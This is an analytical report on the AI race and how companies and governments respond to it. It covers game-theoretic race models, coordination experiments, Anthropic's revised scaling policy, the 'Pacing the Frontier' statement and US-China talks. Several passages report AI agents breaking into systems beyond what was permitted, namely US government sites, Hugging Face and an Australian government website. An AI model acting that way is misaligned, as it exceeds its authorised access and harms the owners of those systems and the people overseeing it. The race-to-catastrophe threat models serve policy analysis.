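Another objection is that having nobody in charge is an advantage. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for this in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He was answering economists who believed that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek argued that no board could ever have that information, because it is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly and is often hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will wait for a delivery and which will go elsewhere.

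Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it in one place. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, perhaps because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and firms all over the world use less tin without being ordered to and without knowing why it is scarce.

Matt Ridley, a British writer, takes a similar view of inventions. According to Econlib's review of his book *How Innovation Works*, he sees innovation as a process of selection, in which people try many designs and users keep the useful ones. He thinks anyone who tried to direct this process would lose at least as many opportunities as they gained.

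Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and it allows the head office to process far more of that data. Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns the assets with one in which local managers own them. If managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, local ownership always produces more. If it can, headquarters is certain to do better when

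λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and, working alone, each manager could produce 20% of the value that their extra effort would have without coordination. If headquarters can handle information from only 20 cafés, coordination has to make managers' extra effort about six times as valuable before central ownership is certain to be the better arrangement. If AI lets headquarters handle information from all 100, about 1.2 times is enough.

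Early evidence from retailing fits the model. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. Both examples predate modern AI, so they show only that older information technology could have this effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, because AI does badly on rare cases with little data and people may want a human judge or doctor even when a machine would do as well.

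Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot more than his case against planning an entire economy. A chain that runs every shop from headquarters still learns from market prices and can still lose customers to a rival. But if AI makes firms larger and more centralised, the absence of a planner will be less reassuring, because a few companies will make decisions that thousands of managers used to make. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can become political power.

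Hayek's argument also works less well for harm to outsiders. Prices reflect what a firm must pay for tin or labour, but not the harm its smoke does to neighbours, and Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* that competition does not solve that problem. Ridley's process of selection has the same gap, because it responds to customers, who can reject a bad chatbot, but not to graduates whom a company never hired.

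### The problem of many hands

If AI does hurt that graduate, it may be impossible to say who should answer for it. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. People usually blame whoever caused a harm, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it. When hundreds of people contribute, there may be nobody who meets all three conditions.

Suppose a graduate can't find a first job in accounting. Investors funded a lab that trained an AI model, a software company built the model into a product, and several accounting firms paused hiring while they tried it. Congress created no programme to help. None of them intended to shut graduates out, and each can truthfully say the result would have been much the same without them. Rhodes describes the same problem on a larger scale as a circle of excuses, in which labs, governments and markets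 each point to another. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that every company can believe it is acting responsibly even when the race as a whole is irresponsible.

People can be responsible for harm that would have happened without them. If two factories each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, the fish would have died even if one of the factories had released nothing. It would be absurd to conclude that neither factory killed them, and courts can hold both liable. The law can also hold someone liable without deciding who was at fault, as workers' compensation did for industrial accidents.

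Sometimes it is clear which company was involved in an incident. Görgen recounts that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the country's financial markets regulator. But the White House commitment that the companies signed days later doesn't name a public authority to which they must report such incidents. That gap results from a political choice, not from difficulty in tracing causes.

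It is harder to hold anyone liable for job losses, because a firm that decides not to hire someone has usually broken no law. Even if investigators could trace a missing job to one model and one manager, neither the lab that built the model nor the firm would owe the applicant anything. A government could tax AI and support everyone who is out of work, without determining who caused their unemployment. This would help the applicant, but it would hold AI companies responsible for what they build only if the tax depended on what their products do.

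## Does a race without rules end in coordination failure?

If nobody directs the AI companies, the outcome depends on how they respond to one another. Many people describe their race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Others compare it to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to show restraint if it trusts the other to do the same, but not otherwise. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's original story, hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but each may run off after a hare. Two labs in a stag hunt may only need to reassure each other, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires somebody to enforce an agreement.

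### Two labs and one prize

An example with invented numbers shows how one game can turn into the other. Two labs race to build a powerful AI. The winner gets 100 points and the loser 20, but if the winner's AI causes a disaster, both get nothing. Each lab can be careful or hasty. A careful winner causes a disaster 2% of the time, and a hasty winner causes one with probability r. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty lab beats a careful one 90% of the time.

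If both labs are careful, each can expect 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20), or 58.8 points. The same method gives one lab's expected points in the other cases:

| Risk from haste | This lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 20% | Careful | 58.8 | 24.2 |
| r = 20% | Hasty | 74.0 | 48.0 |
| r = 60% | Careful | 58.8 | 17.0 |
| r = 60% | Hasty | 38.0 | 24.0 |

When r is 20%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, so both are hasty and expect 48 points each, although they would expect 58.8 each if both were careful. When r is 60%, the race is a stag hunt. A lab then does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but it should still be hasty if its rival is hasty, because a careful lab would usually lose and would suffer from the rival's disasters anyway.

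Once r exceeds about 37%, a lab whose rival is careful does best by being careful too, because the extra wins from haste no longer make up for the disasters. Above about 77%, being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does.

Nobody knows r in advance, so which game the labs play depends on what they believe r to be, and one optimistic lab is enough to start a race. Suppose one lab believes r is 20% and the other believes it is 60%. The first will be hasty whatever its rival does. The second, knowing this, expects 24 points from haste and 17 from care, so it is hasty too, even though it thinks a disaster is more likely than not.

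Labs that agree about the risk still need some trust, but they need less of it as the danger grows. If both think r is 40%, a lab should be careful only if it is at least 84% sure that its rival will be. At 60%, it needs to be only 25% sure.

### How bad is a disaster?

The choice also depends on how much worse a disaster is than losing. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes this point with a simpler game in which the United States and China, or two labs, each decide whether to build superintelligent AI or pause. If winning is worth W, a disaster means a loss of D, and pausing is worth nothing, building alone is better than pausing only when the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D). That limit is 10% for someone who thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. In the earlier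 example with two labs, if each lab loses 900 points in a disaster instead of ending up with nothing, mutual care sustains itself once the risk reaches about 5.5%, rather than 37%.

The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that cooperation is possible by the executives' own reckoning. This doesn't quite follow, because an executive may think that AI is dangerous in general but that his own lab would handle it better than any other, which is a reason to hurry. Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on the post, is that someone who expects AI to cure ageing may accept a high risk, because winning quickly could mean living for centuries instead of dying.

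### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Real labs can choose from many degrees of caution, and there are more than two of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of such a race at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It has these parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
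- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill decides the race more than cutting corners does.

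The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

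Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
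| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so the danger is greater when the race is close. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, cannot adjust their risks to their position.

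These results have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race is safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams knew almost nothing about how they compared with their rivals, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today public tests rank the labs' models within days of release and show the leaders close together. This is much nearer to the dangerous case, in which teams know where they stand in a close race.

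Enmity may be easier to change than technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share very large profits. The two-lab example shows why this might work. If the loser gets 60 points instead of 20, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt even at r = 20%, because mutual care is worth 78.4 to each lab, slightly more than the 77.9 a lab would get by being hasty against a careful rival.

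### What later models changed

Knowing rivals' capabilities does not always make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states competing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, making capabilities public is safer in the model than leaving each state to know only its own, unless a small lead makes victory much more likely. In "Racing to the Precipice", even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which helps explain why it found shared knowledge more dangerous.

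The country that is behind may also show restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if two countries are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has limited abilities, the one behind holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. That restraint can fail between bitter enemies. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) add that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries with it. No outsider has to enforce the bargain, but when the prize is large, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

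The number of competitors matters in other models too. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and they shift resources towards speed when the industry is split into more firms. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence is worth less than nothing to them on average. Mergers can reduce the danger in some versions of the model, but they would also concentrate power.

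However, haste does not always harm society. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race over many rounds in which developers who skip precautions save money and move faster, but bear the risk themselves. Under that assumption, private and public interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and speed, and a blanket rule against haste could do more harm than good. The assumption fits a company that might ruin itself with a bad product better than one whose AI might injure strangers.

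In most of these models, each side chooses how careful to be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, instead ask when two firms will stop. Both keep improving a technology, and each improvement raises their profits but may trigger a disaster that ends profits for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop once the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival stands still. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and stop too. The firms would have done better to stop together earlier.

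If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, because the first to stop would lose ground for too long. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also make matters worse. In one numerical example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational enough to stop, and a disaster would come after one unit of time on average. If the news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop on the same date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. A firm gains by stopping first only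 if the news takes less than 0.6 units. Inspections that shorten the delay, but not by enough, could therefore undo an agreement that rested on trust.

### What people do when disaster threatens

People in experiments cooperate more than simple theory predicts, but not reliably. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave groups of six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the target of €120, the students had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the money they had kept, depending on the group. Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

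When the risk of losing the remaining money was 10%, giving nothing made sense. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20, while one who paid nothing would keep €36 on average even if the group failed. When the risk was 90%, students in a group that gave nothing would keep only €4 each on average, yet half of the groups still failed. As in a stag hunt, a serious danger made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

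Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that knowing where the danger begins matters even more. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

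When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. When they knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the target was a random number between 100 and 200, groups bought about 77 chips on average, and every group suffered the loss. These groups had proposed more chips than the groups with a known target, but most of their students then bought fewer than they had pledged.

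The collapse occurs because one more chip can cost its buyer more than it is worth. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the target could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip raises the chance of reaching it by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying the last chip therefore pays only if R is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this limit with 500 students. With a target between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten guaranteed that they would avoid the loss, and the others had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a target between 140 and 160, no group avoided it.

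Better information partway through a game may help groups cooperate, if it is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated Milinski's game with 240 people and a 90% loss for groups that missed the target. Nine of ten groups raised $120 when they knew it was the target, compared with three of ten when the target could be anything from $0 to $240. Narrowing the range to $84–$156 halfway through barely helped. When it was narrowed to $108–$132 instead, seven of ten groups raised $120, although with so few groups the increase could be due to chance.

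AI developers have no agreed measure, comparable to temperature in climate negotiations, of the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to build, so their uncertainty is probably wider than any these students faced. If the results carry over, the labs could agree that a disaster would be terrible and still fail to prevent it. However, the students were paying into a fund, not racing one another, and their stakes were small.

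One experiment did involve a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 people who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had often been unsafe might lose everything. The highest possible risk of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

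Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally dislike risk would play more safely than others. Neither prediction came true. In a later look at the data, they found that people responded to their rivals. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play. That link was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

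### Ostrom's conditions

People in a prisoner's dilemma sometimes manage to cooperate. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied groups, including the fishers of Alanya, that had protected shared resources without a private owner or a government. Many economists had thought that a shared pasture or fishery needed one or the other. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported that people in experiments overharvest less when they can talk to one another, contrary to game theory's predictions. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them.

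In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom listed eight conditions that most long-lasting arrangements had met. AI developers meet few of them:

| Ostrom's condition | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly: few companies can build the best models, but others catch up within months |
| Rules suit local circumstances and share costs fairly | No binding rules in common |
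| People who must follow the rules can help to change them | Companies could, if they had common rules |
| Monitors who answer to the users check what they do | Rarely: METR saw Anthropic's internal data, but most labs have had no such review |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated breaches | None between companies |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | No common forum with that job |
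| Governments let users make their own rules | Doubtful: competition law may forbid rivals to agree to slow down |
| Small groups fit into larger ones | Hardly: little connects American and Chinese companies |

The developers do have some advantages over fishers, because there are only a few leading labs and their executives know one another and can talk whenever they like. But fishers can see their catch shrink over several seasons and correct their rules, whereas the first clear sign of a dangerous AI might be the disaster it causes. Ostrom's conditions are also patterns in past successes, so meeting them would not guarantee success.

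Fishers also expect to meet again next season, and repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two labs in the example race repeatedly with r at 20%, and a disaster ends the series. Each lab stays careful until the other is hasty, then is hasty in every later race. Each lab then does better by staying careful as long as the chance of another race is above about 40%. This strategy fits a market in which labs release new models every few months. It fails if they believe that the next model could win the race permanently, because the loser would have no later race in which to retaliate.

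### Can talk of a race create one?

Some critics think that describing AI as a race helps to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it discourages cooperation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. They say it should take this effect into account, which the usual case for racing fails to do because it treats the opponent's choice as fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. It also notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

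The objection is strongest in a stag hunt. At r = 60%, a lab that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of being careful should be careful too. If a politician convinces it that the chance is only 10%, it should be hasty. Its rival will see this and be hasty as well, so the prediction will have come true partly because the politician made it. At r = 20%, the same prediction changes nothing, since both labs would have been hasty anyway.

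A mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. But by 1942, Germany had given up hope of building one in time for the war. When Allied investigators discovered this in late 1944, one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. The work continued, and by then it had other purposes and a great deal of funding.

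AI companies also have reasons to compete besides political speeches. They want the same customers, researchers and investors, and they can see one another's products. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment responded to their rivals' actions without needing a politician to tell them they were in a race. More careful language might prevent some needless haste, especially between governments that know little about each other's projects, but it would not remove the real rewards for getting ahead.

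### When the answer is yes

A race without rules is most likely to end in coordination failure when each lab thinks the risk is real but modest, expects the winner to take nearly everything, and believes there will be no second race. Even labs that fear a disaster can fail to coordinate if they can't see what their rivals are doing or don't know where the danger begins. Rivals can avoid this failure without anyone in charge when they agree that the danger is large, can quickly see whether others are holding back, and would not lose too much by coming second.

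The AI race has some features of both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That answer fits either game, since players in both prefer joint restraint to everyone racing. The games differ in whether a player would keep a promise to pause if he could break it unseen. Since the labs disagree about the risk and keep much of their work secret, coordination seems more likely than not to fail without some outside rule or inspection.

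The rule may not have to be severe. In the example with r at 20%, a 16-point penalty for haste is enough to keep a lab careful if its rival is careful, and a 24-point penalty makes care the best choice even if its rival is hasty. If inspectors catch only half of the hasty labs, the penalties must double. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, changed countries' incentives in a similar way by restricting trade with those that didn't join.

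Even if labs coordinate successfully, the public could still be worse off than it would like. When both labs in the example are careful, there is a 2% chance of disaster. The labs may accept that risk for an even chance at 100 points, but people outside the labs share the risk and have no claim on the prize.

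## What have AI companies and governments done about the race?

In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would support a pause if every competitor joined. Over the following months, AI companies set out the conditions in more detail and asked governments to organise a slowdown. By late November, no two labs or governments had announced an agreement to slow down.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

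In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules for its own models. The company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

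Anthropic (2026) gave reasons other than competition in a separate post. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models existed before they ended. Anthropic might also need security strong enough to stop the best state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considered impossible at present. Anthropic would still face these problems if it had no rivals, but it would then have time to wait.

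The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. First, if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses that lead. Second, it will wait if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. The first promise closely resembles the behaviour of the leading team in "Racing to the Precipice", which takes only as much care as its lead allows. A lead of a month or two would allow little delay. The second promise lapses if even one of those competitors is careless, or if Anthropic can't see what one of them is doing.

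These promises now concern the near future. Anthropic's working definition of a highly capable model is one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. The estimate uses a different baseline, but it suggests that such a model is close.

The old policy influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks. Rivals copied the easier parts, such as publishing a plan and filtering dangerous answers. Anthropic abandoned the harder part before that part had required it to stop anything. By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times, according to its own list of versions, so rivals could hardly rely on a promise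 that Anthropic could rewrite at will.

### Offers with conditions

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote in *When AI builds itself* on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They argued that a lab that paused alone would mostly change who was in front. They expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

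Critics questioned Anthropic's motive. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself* reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion only days before.

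The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic is insincere. Anthropic promised to stop only if its rivals did too, and they haven't. It could still show that it is serious, for example by publishing the exact conditions under which it would stop or by letting outsiders monitor its data centres.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had taken a different position. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab. The same month, Sam Altman told political leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*.

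OpenAI's detailed proposals would help officials learn more about the pace of AI development but give them no way to change it. A federal centre would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend safeguards, not block a model. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also asked for stronger export controls to protect America's advantage in computing power.

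On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) went further in *Built for broad benefit*, calling for an international organisation that could, among other things, help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In the same post, they named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals and said they expected AI to do a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. They see no contradiction, because they think people will need AI's help to make AI safe. But an automated researcher could also make the race much faster.

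In July Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set AI safety standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). His proposal resembles the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled in "The IAEA Solution", in which a leader shares discoveries with a country that gives up a dangerous technology. Sharing the technology would give countries a reason to join, but the United States would have to be willing to give up some of its lead.

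### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A lab can therefore pause without waiting for its rivals, at least temporarily and after a serious enough incident.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their only request was for the US government to back international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

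The list of signatories had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day it had 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab. The signatories were unusually senior and included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

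Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the companies want a neutral body, backed by governments, to hold every lab to the same rules and check that each is slowing down. Competition law is another reason to involve a government. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the statement, mentioned antitrust problems among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

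The AI Daily Brief listed the main criticisms: the labs wanted rules that would favour them, the signatories were naive about China, and the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

The charge of self-interest is hard to judge because the signatories proposed no rules. But a slowdown at the frontier could help the leading companies keep their lead, and most of the signatories work for those companies. The objection about China would be stronger if the signatories had called for American labs to stop alone. They asked for an international effort because they recognised that countries, like companies, are under pressure not to slow down first. Their plan does depend on China's consent, which they could not promise.

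The objection that labs could stop by themselves is only partly convincing, because a lab that stopped alone might fall behind. But a lab doesn't need Washington's help to propose terms or fund research on inspections. In their joint statement of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of the three state AI laws called on the labs to create a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Competition law might make such an agreement risky. OpenAI had asked the government to clarify that labs may legally cooperate on safety, but its examples were sharing test methods and threat warnings, not agreeing to slow down.

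Other critics thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, called it progress but said the signatories should have written plainly that society may need to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed with Soares's wording but thought many fewer people would have signed a statement that used it. The statement is therefore good evidence that people at rival labs want the option to slow down, but it gives little indication of how many would use it.

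### The Security Council meets

On 23 September Amodei and Altman appeared before the United Nations Security Council. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

The American labs had come to ask the council for help, but the US government advised against giving it and refused to consider global control. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and that international bodies should limit themselves to sharing good practice, The Indian Express reported. Kratsios has a point about ignorance, but an international body could also help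 governments understand the technology.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more open to cooperation. He called for better regulation and cross-border work on AI emergencies, and warned against technological cliques that force countries to take sides. He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Xi Jinping has offered developing countries open-source AI, including an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

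Open models make a slowdown harder to organise, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. But they can also help defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive told the council that his company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because American models refused more of its requests.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments made more progress in private. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. After a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. But Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety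 channel*.

One likely use of the channel is to warn the other country that an AI agent has broken into computers there. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. In the United States, three states have passed laws requiring such reports, but Congress has not. The channel will be of little use if a company takes months to tell its own government about an incident. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June.

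The November results were modest. Early in the month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the new dialogue had begun. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report in Russian state media. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

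Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders had gathered. On 19 November Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Fox News reported the same day that Trump had said both leaders wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

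Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without a person involved. He said this would not affect their competition for supremacy in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the meeting.

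The countries could agree on these points because neither had to give up much. Few generals want a machine to be able to start a war without their approval, and a country loses little by warning the other about an accident. Such agreements can still prevent a disaster. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 made misunderstandings less likely, though both countries went on building missiles for years.

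Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Florida. Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to make a single set of global AI safety standards central to the group's discussions.

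### What inspectors would have to check

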